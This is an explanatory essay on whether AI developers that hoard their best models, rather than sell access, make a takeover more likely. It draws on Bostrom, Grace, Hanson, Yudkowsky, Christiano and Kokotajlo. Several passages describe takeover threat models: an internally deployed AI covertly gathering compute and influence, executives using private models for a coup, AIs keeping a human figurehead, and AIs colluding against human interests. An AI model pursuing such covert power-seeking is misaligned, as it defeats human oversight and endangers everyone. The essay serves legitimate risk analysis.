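# Selling AI or hoarding it: which is more likely to lead to a takeover, and how the choice gets made

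## The question and the terms it needs

An organisation that builds a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) can sell access to it, or keep the system and use it for its own plans. Katja Grace (2014) raised this choice in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about what may follow once machines think better than people do. The group had reached the fifth chapter, on whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. Grace asked whether successful projects would sell the systems they had built or "hoard them in the hope of soon taking over the world".

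The first question is whether hoarding AI makes a takeover more likely than selling it does. The second is whether anyone really chooses between the two, or whether costs, rivals and governments settle the matter first. The risk depends on both answers. If hoarding were more dangerous but no project could afford it for long, the danger would be mostly theoretical. But the same danger could arise without anyone plotting it if ordinary commercial pressure led companies to keep their best systems to themselves.

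In Grace's wording, the hoarder hopes to rule, but a developer can hoard for other reasons. In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally, because many employees no longer believed the strongest models were safe to release. Mills (2026) reported this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. So it makes sense to define hoarding by conduct. A developer hoards when it keeps an AI, or the ideas behind it, for its own use, whatever its reasons.

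### Takeover and decisive advantage

A project is the company, state programme or other group that builds and controls an AI system. A takeover happens when a small group of people, or an AI system, gains control of a state or the world and others cannot undo it. The small group may be only part of a project. Bostrom's chapter, in Grace's summary, distinguishes the people who work on a project from the people who control it, and a handful of people may control a project with thousands of employees.

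Bostrom calls a sufficient lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination" (quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, 2023). That paper adds a stricter test, under which the holder must have an effective counter to every move its opponents could make. The threshold depends on the technology others have. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have sufficed to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Similarly, an AI that would overwhelm a world with nothing comparable might give its owner no decisive lead over ten rivals whose systems are nearly as good.

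Writers disagree about whether any project will get that far. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that powerful AI could yield such an advantage, for instance through new weapons of mass destruction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rates the chance lower than advocates of an AI race do, partly because progress may come in steps too small for any one to be decisive.

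A project could also hold a decisive advantage and never use it. Readers of Grace's post argued over the United States in 1945, then the only country with atomic bombs. One thought it could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities but chose not to. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third argued that a government facing equal chances of hegemony and destruction would probably not take the risk. Grace's reply is the most useful for thinking about companies. She wrote that even if the country as a whole could have dominated the world, any small group inside it would have found that hard.

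If the holder did use its advantage to the full, the outcome might be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The term is neutral and covers a democratic world republic as well as a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. States could therefore form a singleton by agreement, without a takeover, while a coup in one country would be a takeover that left the rest of the world's governments in place.

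### Who takes over

A takeover by a project's leaders differs from a takeover by the AI in whether the AI does what its makers intend. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguishes the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers want, from the political problem, which is how to ensure that the people and institutions AI empowers use it for the common good. If an AI seizes power against its makers' wishes, they have failed to solve the control problem. If leaders seize power with an obedient AI, they have solved the control problem, at least for their own purposes, but everyone else still faces the political problem.

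Both dangers can start from the same unreleased system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes one scenario in which an AI that a company uses for its own research covertly pursues its own goals, gathering computing resources and influence over its successors. In another, an executive and a few trusted researchers have privileged access to a new model and gradually use it for personal ends, up to a coup against an elected government. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) likewise finds that the two threats develop in much the same way. They can also be hard to tell apart. A comment under that post imagines AIs that are almost certain to win but keep a human leader in place, who believes he is in charge, because a human face is convenient in international politics. The commenter was not sure which kind of takeover this would be, and the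 definitions above don't settle it.

The two are still worth keeping apart, because a single policy can make one less likely and the other more likely. Bostrom expected that if developers published their code and methods, a small group would be less likely to monopolise advanced AI. He also expected a tighter race, in which the leading developer could no longer pause to make its system safe without losing its lead. Selling access is a much weaker form of openness, so his conclusion does not fully apply to it, but the same trade-off might. Selling also changes the risk from the AI itself because, as Grace observes, copies serving many different owners may not act as one agent.

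### From open weights to secrecy

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them using enormous amounts of text and other data to improve the model's outputs. Whoever has the file and enough chips can run the model, modify it and train away its safeguards. Selling and hoarding differ largely in who holds the file, who may send the model questions, and who knows that it exists. Developers have at least seven options, listed here from most open to most closed.

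1. The developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its R1 model in January 2025.
2. The developer keeps the weights and sells access to all who pay. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers the model to individuals and organisations alike.
3. Only customers who pass a check can buy. Anthropic reserves Mythos 5.1 for approved cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations; it is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.1, with fewer restrictions, according to TechSpot. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking abilities, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes.
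4. The developer sells a weaker model and keeps its best one. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they offer the public. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.
5. Outsiders can buy what the model makes but cannot use the model. A company might have its AI design a drug, for example, and sell only the drug.
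6. Nobody outside the organisation benefits from the model except indirectly. This is internal deployment, the use of an AI system only inside the organisation that built it. Meta's TestGen-LLM, a tool that wrote code for Instagram and Facebook and that Meta used only in-house, is an example from Stix and colleagues.
7. The developer does not let outsiders know that the model exists. Public examples are scarce for the obvious reason. A partial one is a model that Anthropic had in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT: it was as capable as ChatGPT, an employee later told a journalist.

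A model can move along this range, sometimes quickly. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before selling access to it, according to Stix and colleagues. Anthropic at first judged its Mythos class of models too dangerous for general release, but in June 2026 it began selling one of them, Fable 5, to the public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Later that month, the company switched off Fable 5 and the related, restricted model Mythos 5 worldwide after an order from the US government, according to the technology site tbreak. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Customers can therefore lose access to a model even if its developer doesn't want to hoard it.

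A company can also sell some things and hoard others. Bostrom describes openness as "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions". For example, a developer can sell millions of people access to a model while keeping secret the methods that produced it. At the other extreme, a company can plan to sell nothing until its final product is ready. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, has announced that its one product will be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability. Stix and colleagues infer that all the systems it builds on the way will very probably stay inside the company.

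### What changes hands

A customer who buys access gets the model's answers but not the model itself. The customer types into an app, or has a program send a request over the internet through an API (application programming interface), and computers that the seller owns or rents run the model and return its output. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 takes in text and images and returns text, with a limit of one million tokens in and 128,000 out. A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, so a customer who submits a 100,000-token document and gets back 10,000 tokens of analysis pays $1.50. After the sale, the seller can still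 screen requests, block some of them and keep records. Anthropic stores all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect misuse and says it will not train on it, according to VKTR. The seller can also end the service, which a developer that has published its weights cannot do.

Chips, money and research ideas are the resources at stake, because a project can convert each into the others. Chips supply compute, the processing capacity a developer needs to train and run a model. Chip time used to serve customers can't be used for experiments or for training a successor, and that lost use is the opportunity cost of the compute. Money buys more chips, and Bostrom calls computing power "quite fungible with wealth". Ideas make each chip go further. Stix and colleagues work from an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third every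 year, so a developer with a year's worth of unshared ideas could match a rival with three times its chips. Unlike a chip, an idea can be used by any number of projects at once, so it gives a developer an advantage only until the others have it too. Bostrom thought in 2017 that a single company or small group was more likely to get far ahead through a breakthrough in algorithms than by controlling most of the world's computing power.

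In these terms, a seller uses chip time to earn money, which can buy more chips, and a hoarder uses it to develop ideas or pursue its own projects. There are three main views of where that leads. The first is that hoarding leads to power, because a project that uses its best AI for its own research can get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. The second is that sellers outgrow hoarders. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a guest note to Grace's post, expects small groups that keep a technology to themselves to fall behind the larger world that shares it. The third, which Grace took, is that the situation will make one course obviously better, as it would have for a lone inventor of writing, and projects will have little strategy left to decide.

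## The case that hoarding leads to a takeover

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson asked his blog readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering a business plan from a company called UberTool. He doubted that such a plan could work, but it is still the clearest description of what a successful hoarder would have to do. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints it, along with the long argument that followed between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast.

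### UberTool's plan

UberTool makes tools that help improve other tools. Better chip-design software leads to faster chips, for example, and faster chips run better design software. Most such loops are weak or soon run out. Hanson thought that at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had permanently changed the growth rate of the world economy, and UberTool believes it has found another.

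The company might sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them only to make its own toolmakers more productive. It stays closed until its costs are low enough that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson pointed out that with a prize this large, an investor might put money in on a very small chance of success. He then asked what would convince anyone that the chance was even that big.

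UberTool eventually sells what its tools make, but never the tools themselves. Market dominance alone would not be a takeover, since a government could still tax the company, break it up or seize it. The plan leads to a takeover only if the company also leads in weapons, hacking or political influence, or grows too fast for governments to respond.

Hanson also listed the conditions under which the best competitor in any field ends up far ahead of the second best. These include quality depending on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, earlier wins making later wins easier, rivals learning little about each other's work, and firms not needing inputs from one another. He thought farming and industry had spread fairly evenly mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Anyone who expects hoarding to lead to power has to argue that AI will spread less evenly.

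### When the tool is a mind

Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that an ordinary software company could not do what UberTool planned. Suppose a company produces 1% of the technical progress it uses and gets the rest from outside. If it makes its own researchers 50% more productive, the progress available to it rises by only 0.5%. Such gains also tend to fade. A word processor may speed up the typing, but it can't help with the hard part of writing, which happens in the writer's head. The first 50% boost might lead to a further 10%, and that to a further 1%. Hanson's example of a failed UberTool, the team around the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, fits this pattern.

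Yudkowsky wrote that the case would be different "if your UberTool was itself a mind", because an AI that could do research might take over more and more of the intellectual work that a company otherwise gets from the rest of the world. The share of progress produced inside the company would then rise from 1% towards 100%, and a 50% improvement would count almost in full. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which *k* is the number of further fissions that each fission sets off. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so a small change in *k* can decide which happens. He would have distrusted an UberTool company that talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who really believed in such a tool wouldn't act that way.

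Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, expected self-improvement either to peter out quickly or to explode. Human brains have stayed roughly the same while technology has grown more or less exponentially. He argued that if the researchers improved along with the technology, it would be odd for growth to follow the same curve. One reader correctly objected that the equation in the post describes ordinary compound growth, where the rate can take any value, so it doesn't distinguish slow growth from fast. An explosion requires the growth rate to rise as the AI improves. Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect that but no way to calculate it, and he said that nobody could predict the path quantitatively.

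Several of Yudkowsky's reasons concern sudden jumps. An AI that was improving slowly on a thousand processors might hack or rent far more computers. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, every later improvement would then run on all those machines. Another jump might come once the AI understood AI theory as well as human researchers do and could use it to redesign itself. Yudkowsky also imagined a project that finds a product with practically unlimited demand and rents huge amounts of computing power, "using only half of it to pay the bills". So a company could follow this path and still serve customers, as long as it kept enough computing power for its own research.

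Yudkowsky also thought that improvements would stay with whoever made them. In 2008 AI programs were so different that almost none could use what another had learned. This argument is weaker now, because leading models have broadly similar designs and a developer can train one model on the outputs of another. He also didn't think that trade would make people safe. If AIs did exchange improvements, he expected human brains to be left out, and the AIs might then reach an arrangement among themselves that ignored human interests.

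His more durable argument is about supply chains. He guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because nobody could have built more of them without a whole industry of chip factories. A machine that could copy itself from raw materials would not have this limit. The more of its supply chain a project contains, the less it needs trading partners and the faster it can use one improvement to make the next.

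Yudkowsky's most extreme case involves software copies of human brains that run 10,000 times faster than the originals. If one country finds a way to speed them up by 50% and its rivals find it fifty minutes later, the first country's researchers will have had roughly a year of thinking time to look for the next improvement. Today's AI projects are a long way from this. A company may be able to automate its own research, but as long as it buys chips and electricity from others, it produces only part of what it needs to improve its AI.

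### How a month becomes a decisive lead

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes runaway growth with a simple equation, in which the speed at which an AI improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. At first the effort comes from the project's staff and the outside world. As the AI gets more capable it does more of the work, and at some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, it contributes more than everyone else put together.

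In one of Bostrom's illustrations, outside effort is constant and the system's capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. The equation gives infinite capability at 18 months, so it must stop holding before then, as the system approaches physical limits. The result also depends on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier as the AI gets better. If the difficulty stays constant and the AI does all the work, the equation gives steady exponential growth.

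As an illustration, suppose two projects follow such a curve exactly one month apart and neither learns anything from the other. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is about 4% more capable than the follower. When the leader reaches a thousand times its crossover level, the follower has reached about 25 times that level, so the leader is about forty times as capable while still only one month ahead.

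Whether this happens depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the usual lag between rivals. Takeoff is Bostrom's word for the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the Cold War superpowers considered strategically important, including the atomic bomb and human spaceflight, and found that the second country was between one month and five years behind the first. A fast takeoff would take hours, days or weeks, so the first project would almost certainly finish before another had started. In a slow takeoff, lasting many years or decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. Either outcome is possible if the takeoff's length falls between these two.

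A project can gain a large lead in capability even if its rival starts before it finishes. Bostrom imagines a year-long takeoff, with nine months from human level to the crossover, when the system begins to drive most of its own improvement, and three more months to strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, but its rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. For those three months, the leader has a superintelligence while its rival's system still depends mostly on human researchers. Bostrom thinks the leader could use that time to disable its competitors for good.

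He gives two reasons why the follower might not be able to close the gap by copying. First, a project too far behind may be unable to use what it learns, because the leader's newer methods don't work on older systems. Second, an AI project may leak less as machines take over the work. Rivals can hire or bribe a company's disgruntled employees, but an AI system might have no parts with interests of their own, and so no potential informers. The second reason holds only once the AI does most of the work, and only if its copies act as one.

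*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers what would happen if the United States built artificial superintelligence (ASI) before China did. It warns that a small lead could grow rapidly once one group has automated AI research, but it rejects the idea that getting there a week early would be enough to guarantee supremacy. If Chinese systems always stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would probably keep its power. An economic model from RAND, an American research organisation, examines several gaps between a leading and a trailing economy, including the quality of their technology, how intensively they use it and how much hardware they have. It explores when feedback between these gaps turns a temporary lead into a lasting one. This matters for hoarding because a project that leads in quality but uses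 its system only for research may fall behind on the other measures.

A project with a decisive lead would then have to choose to use it. Bostrom lists several things that tend to hold people back. One is a dislike of all-or-nothing gambles, the reason a reader of Grace's post gave for American restraint in 1945. People also have moral limits, and they know that revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised. Conspirators also have to worry about each other. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. A single AI with unlimited ambitions might have none of these inhibitions. For human leaders, a large enough technical lead would at least make conquest less destructive. Conquering the world by nuclear war would have been appalling even for the country with the only bombs,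 but a state that could disarm everyone else without killing anyone would be far more tempted.

### Winning without an explosion

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, argued in 2019 that a hoarder could get a decisive lead even without a sudden explosion. Christiano, on the other side of the debate, expected AI to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread over many projects and countries. Kokotajlo accepted this assumption and asked how far ahead one project would need to be.

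During and after the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a lead of 30 years was probably enough to defeat the rest of the world. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once iron-hulled steamships arrived. A country with the weapons of 1940 could have beaten any coalition armed with those of 1910. No country ever got that far ahead of all the others, but if progress runs 10 times faster, 30 years' worth fits into three years, and if it runs 100 times faster, into 0.3 years, or less than four months. Leads of this length are fairly common in technology today. So, he concluded, a project that entered the period of rapid progress with a lead of 0.3 to 3 years and kept it for a few years could take over the world if it chose to.

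That left the question of how a project could keep its lead when the rest of the world combined discovers far more than it does. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which every project discovers ideas and either publishes each one or keeps it secret. A project can use all published ideas plus its own secrets. The more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas. One project has 50 secret ideas, another has 20 and a third publishes everything. They can use 1,050, 1,020 and 1,000 ideas respectively. The biggest hoarder has the most to work with, even if the other two find more ideas between them, because it can use most of what everyone else invents. Having the most ideas also lets it add to its stock fastest.

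Kokotajlo argued that the hoarder would not run out of money or lose its secrets. He pointed out that AI companies could already go years without a profit, funded by investors or a rich parent company, and he saw no reason for that to change. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early on, backed by huge investments or government money, but keep reading what everyone else publishes. He saw at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over, even if progress were as gradual as Christiano expected.

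He didn't expect a company's managers to be the ones who used it. He worried more about an AI in the leading project that did not share its makers' aims. He thought a project that did control its AI might decline to take over and help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means "decisive strategic advantage") that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. His model showed that the leader's stock of secret ideas would grow, but his conclusion followed only if the leader stayed a fixed number of months or years ahead. When everyone is learning faster, a rival needs less time to make up the same number of ideas.

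The same percentage lead in knowledge gives a shorter head start when knowledge grows faster. If knowledge is a single quantity that grows at a steady compound rate, the leader's head start in years is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its knowledge and its rival's, divided by the growth rate. As an invented example, if the leader has 10% more usable knowledge and knowledge grows by 3% a year, the head start is ln 1.1 / 0.03, or 3.2 years. If growth speeds up to 30% a year and the leader still has 10% more, the head start falls to 0.32 years, because the rival closes the same gap in a tenth of the time.

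The lead a project needs shrinks in the same way. Knowledge grows by a factor of about 2.5 in thirty years at 3% growth, or in three years at 30%.

| Growth of knowledge per year | Head start from 10% more knowledge | Head start equal to a 2.5-to-1 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2 years | 30 years |
| 30% | 0.32 years | 3 years |
| 300% | 12 days | 0.3 years |

In his 2019 argument, Kokotajlo used the right-hand column, where the required lead falls from 30 years to 3 and then to 0.3, but overlooked the middle column. In every row, the leader has about a tenth of the lead it needs, so speed alone doesn't bring it any closer to domination. One reader of the retraction asked whether the ability to take over might depend on the lead in ideas anyway. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and that a better model would probably assume this.

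A project can keep its lead in time as growth accelerates, but only under special conditions. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas to themselves to identical cars entering a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars speed up, the distance between them grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. Using the figures above, a project that is three years ahead at 3% growth has only about 9% more knowledge than its rival. If it is still three years ahead once growth has reached 30%, it has about 2.5 times as much knowledge as its rival. Bostrom's curve works this way too, because each AI speeds up only its own progress.

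Suppose that only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own staff and 90% from public research. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind that pushes both cars forward. The leading car still gains a little distance, but most of the acceleration reaches both cars at the same moment, so the gap in seconds shrinks. He writes that keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold acceleration would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

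His gradual scenario differs from the explosive ones in how widely progress is shared. If a project's own AI causes the acceleration and its rivals can't use that AI or its discoveries, a short lead in time can become an enormous lead in knowledge. If progress speeds up because of ideas that everyone shares, the same lead shrinks to weeks. A decisive advantage therefore becomes less likely the more widely progress is shared. In reply to a reader who thought the post's central claim still stood, Kokotajlo wrote that his corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion.

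### What survives the correction

Kokotajlo allowed that a project could start with a decisive lead. If it somehow had 2.5 times its rivals' knowledge when the acceleration began, it would not need to gain any more. Christiano allowed for something similar in the comments on Grace's post. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, he wrote, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely because it would have to take most people by surprise, and he expected better communication to make it even less likely.

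A state might also be able to take over by hoarding AI, even if a company could not. Kokotajlo imagined a government that taxes a booming AI economy and spends the money on a secret project. The project would get richer as the economy grew, without selling anything. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, though he didn't think a company could.

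Kokotajlo answered that a company could take over without defeating a state in battle. Small groups have often gained control of large ones, and he pictured a corporation capturing the US government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". He usually also imagined that the company's own AIs had already taken control of it. Capturing a government this way might require much less than a 2.5-to-1 advantage over the whole world, since the company would need to be ahead only in the skills it used.

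The last possibility is that one project produces a large share of all progress. Kokotajlo suggested, as a judgement he did not derive, that 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. The same kind of rough arithmetic shows how much this depends on whether the others publish. Suppose older knowledge soon stops mattering, and the leader makes 30% of the new discoveries and keeps them secret. If the other 70% are public, the leader has all the new discoveries and its rivals have 70% of them, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. To reach 2.5 to 1, the leader would have to make about 60% of the discoveries. It might get there, since its share would grow if its secrets made it faster.

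If nobody publishes and seven rivals each make 10% of the discoveries, the leader, with its 30%, has three times as much new knowledge as any of them. The real gap would be smaller, because projects working on the same problems often find the same answers. But Bostrom's paper on openness also suggests that secrecy favors large projects over small ones. If every project had to make all the discoveries itself, he argued, a project twice as large would have more than twice the chance of winning. It would have only about twice the chance if everyone shared everything and the winner was whoever added one last insight.

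A leader that hoards therefore gains most when its rivals hoard too. If those seven rivals traded their discoveries with one another but not with the leader, each would have 70% of the new knowledge, while the leader would have 30%.

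## The case that sellers outgrow hoarders

A project that keeps its AI to itself gives up the money customers would have paid for it. Paul Christiano thinks this loss is usually enough to make hoarding fail. In a guest note in Grace's post, he writes that most technologies spread to the whole world, or in wartime to a single country or alliance, and rarely give a small group lasting power over everyone else. Unless its advantage is big enough to make up for its size, a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, so bigger groups overtake it.

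A small group with a better technology usually doesn't keep it to itself. A technology is more useful when more people use it, so the owner does better by selling or leasing it. For example, a company with a better way to design chips could use it on a few of its own designs or charge every chipmaker for it. War is different because the buyer may be an enemy. Even then, Christiano expects countries to form alliances and share technology within them until only a handful of factions are left. Anyone who thinks AI will give one project a decisive advantage therefore has to explain why AI would differ from most technologies.

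### How big a jump would be enough

Bostrom's explanation is that an AI project might suddenly become far more productive. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he found conceivable but unlikely. Such an increase would let the team do $10 trillion worth of work, about an eighth of annual world output at the time (about $80 trillion).

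One reader, diegocaleiro, thought Christiano was asking for too much, since a project might only need to beat the armies of the northern hemisphere and could steal what others produced. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A project that relied on theft would also have to be better at it than everyone else, and he thought AI seemed better suited to production than to war. He also thought governments were much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal the world's resources and get away with it.

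He allowed that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might have done reasonably well in an all-out conflict in 2014, because the world was completely unprepared. He would have been surprised if that were still true once human-level AI looked plausible. His argument depends on this expectation more than it may seem to, because he measures power by economic size. A project that was exceptionally good at hacking or persuasion might take over while it was still small. Kokotajlo raised this objection in 2019, after a reader pointed out that a billion-dollar project had only about a hundred-thousandth of the world's income. Kokotajlo didn't think income was a good measure of how close anyone was to taking over.

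### Ideas that are for sale

In Kokotajlo's 2019 model, a project could either publish an idea or keep it secret. Christiano objected in the comments that companies usually keep their technology private but charge others to use it, and the money pays for more research. A project that refuses to sell access ends up with less technology than its ordinary competitors because it can't afford as many chips or other inputs.

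This also makes it harder for a hoarder to live off other people's work. Kokotajlo's biggest hoarder used most of what everyone else invented and paid nothing for it. If its rivals charge for their inventions, the hoarder needs something to sell so that it can buy them. This matters less if most useful research is published in papers, which a hoarder can read for free, and more if it is sold, for example as access to a rival's model.

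The two men also disagreed about what AI progress requires. Christiano thought it depended mainly on computing power, energy, data and other software, all of which money can buy. Kokotajlo gave more weight to talented people exchanging ideas, which would make extra revenue less important. He also asked whether computing power might favour a hoarder, since the project with the most of it could pull ahead while its funds lasted.

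Christiano answered that to have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would already need a large share of the world's spending, which would make it closer to a coalition of states than to a company. Having more than any single rival, but only a small fraction of the total, would be enough only if concentrating chips in one place brought enormous benefits. In that case, it would be strange that investors hadn't already put far more money into a single project. He didn't rule this out, but he thought anyone who expected it should explain why the market had failed so badly.

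### Engelbart's team

Hanson had come to a similar view by asking what a research team needs besides money. In his debate with Yudkowsky, his main example was Douglas Engelbart, who he thought had come closest to carrying out UberTool's plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a system with hypertext, email, video conferencing and the first computer mouse shown to the public.

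Engelbart understood before almost anyone else what computers would be good for, and he led a skilled team for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. The team's tools had not made it dramatically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few important ones, and that these insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. A project that shuts out other users also loses the insights they would have contributed.

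The example is more relevant to small teams than to secretive hoarders, because Engelbart demonstrated his inventions in public. Yudkowsky had a different objection to it. He thought the outcome depended on how quickly a competitor's output became an input to its next improvement, and that this was why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

Hanson returned to the subject in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He said that most innovation consists of many small steps, and that big ideas usually need lots of small ones to make them work. For example, even the largest jumps in the record of the best locomotives since about 1800 account for only a small part of the variation. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but thought it was in line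 with earlier jumps in computing.

In the same interview, Hanson said human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That now looks badly wrong, so his sense of the field's pace doesn't deserve much weight. He could still be right that progress comes in small steps, because a field can move fast by taking many of them quickly. If so, it would be hard for one project to make most of the important discoveries on its own.

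### When a seller catches up

A simple model shows what has to be true for the seller to win. Suppose a seller and a hoarder start with equal research budgets. The seller's budget grows at a rate *s* and the hoarder's at a rate *h*, both compounding continuously. The hoarder has better tools, so each dollar it spends on research achieves as much as *m* of the seller's dollars. The seller catches up when its larger budget makes up for its worse tools, which happens after

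*t* = ln(*m*) / (*s* − *h*) years.

If the hoarder's tools make it three times as productive and the seller's budget grows 100 percentage points a year faster, the seller catches up after 1.1 years. If the difference is 30 points, it takes 3.7 years.

At that moment, the two are doing research at the same speed, but the hoarder has done more in total. If the hoarder's budget never grows, the seller needs 1.9 years to match the hoarder's total in the first case and 6.3 years in the second. So a hoarder whose plan took eighteen months might succeed even if it would eventually have lost.

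The hoarder does better if its tools keep improving relative to the seller's. If *m* grows at a rate *g*, the seller needs ln(*m*) / (*s* − *h* − *g*) years to catch up. If *g* is at least as large as the gap in budget growth, *s* − *h*, the seller never catches up.

Stix and colleagues assumed that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, which is a continuous growth rate of about 110 points. If one project made all of these discoveries and kept them secret, its advantage would grow by 110 points a year. If it made a third of them and everyone could use the rest, its advantage would grow by about 37 points.

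| Yearly growth of the hoarder's threefold advantage | Seller's budget grows 100 points faster | Seller's budget grows 30 points faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 37 points | 1.7 years | never |
| 110 points | never | never |

Whether hoarding or selling wins therefore depends on which grows faster, the advantage a project gets from its secret tools or the money it could have earned by selling. Yudkowsky expected an AI that improved itself to make that advantage grow extremely fast. Christiano expected most progress to come from outside any one project, which would keep the advantage small. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano as the main heir to Hanson's side of the debate, but reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

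The model's assumptions favor the hoarder in one respect. A company that sells access to its AI can still use that AI for its own research, so selling doesn't by itself leave it with worse tools. A hoarder is ahead only if it has a better AI than the seller, or if the seller loses something by selling, such as chips it must now use to serve customers or an advantage over rivals who buy access.

### What customers now pay for

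In 2019 there was little AI revenue to test this against. Christiano said at the time that the most ambitious AI projects didn't trade with the rest of the world because they didn't yet make anything of much value. He expected sales to make a big difference once the projects had something valuable to sell.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Nolan (2026) covered in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That was more than it took in during the whole first half of 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*).

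In the model's terms, twelvefold growth in a year is a continuous rate of about 250 points. If Anthropic's research budget grew that fast, it would overtake a hoarder with a flat budget and a threefold advantage in about five months. Its growth has slowed since. Revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, so the latest quarterly increase was about 46%. At that rate, catching up would take about nine months. OpenAI's revenue rose only from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion between the first and second quarters, and at that rate catching up would take about 20 months.

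Revenue funds only part of a research budget, though, and at OpenAI it funds the smaller part. The Next Web also reports that the company's operating loss rose from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, so sales covered about 35% of its operating costs in the second quarter. Those costs grew 27% from the first quarter, while revenue grew 18%. Investors were paying for most of OpenAI's operations and most of its growth, and Kokotajlo thought a hoarder could survive on investors' money in the same way.

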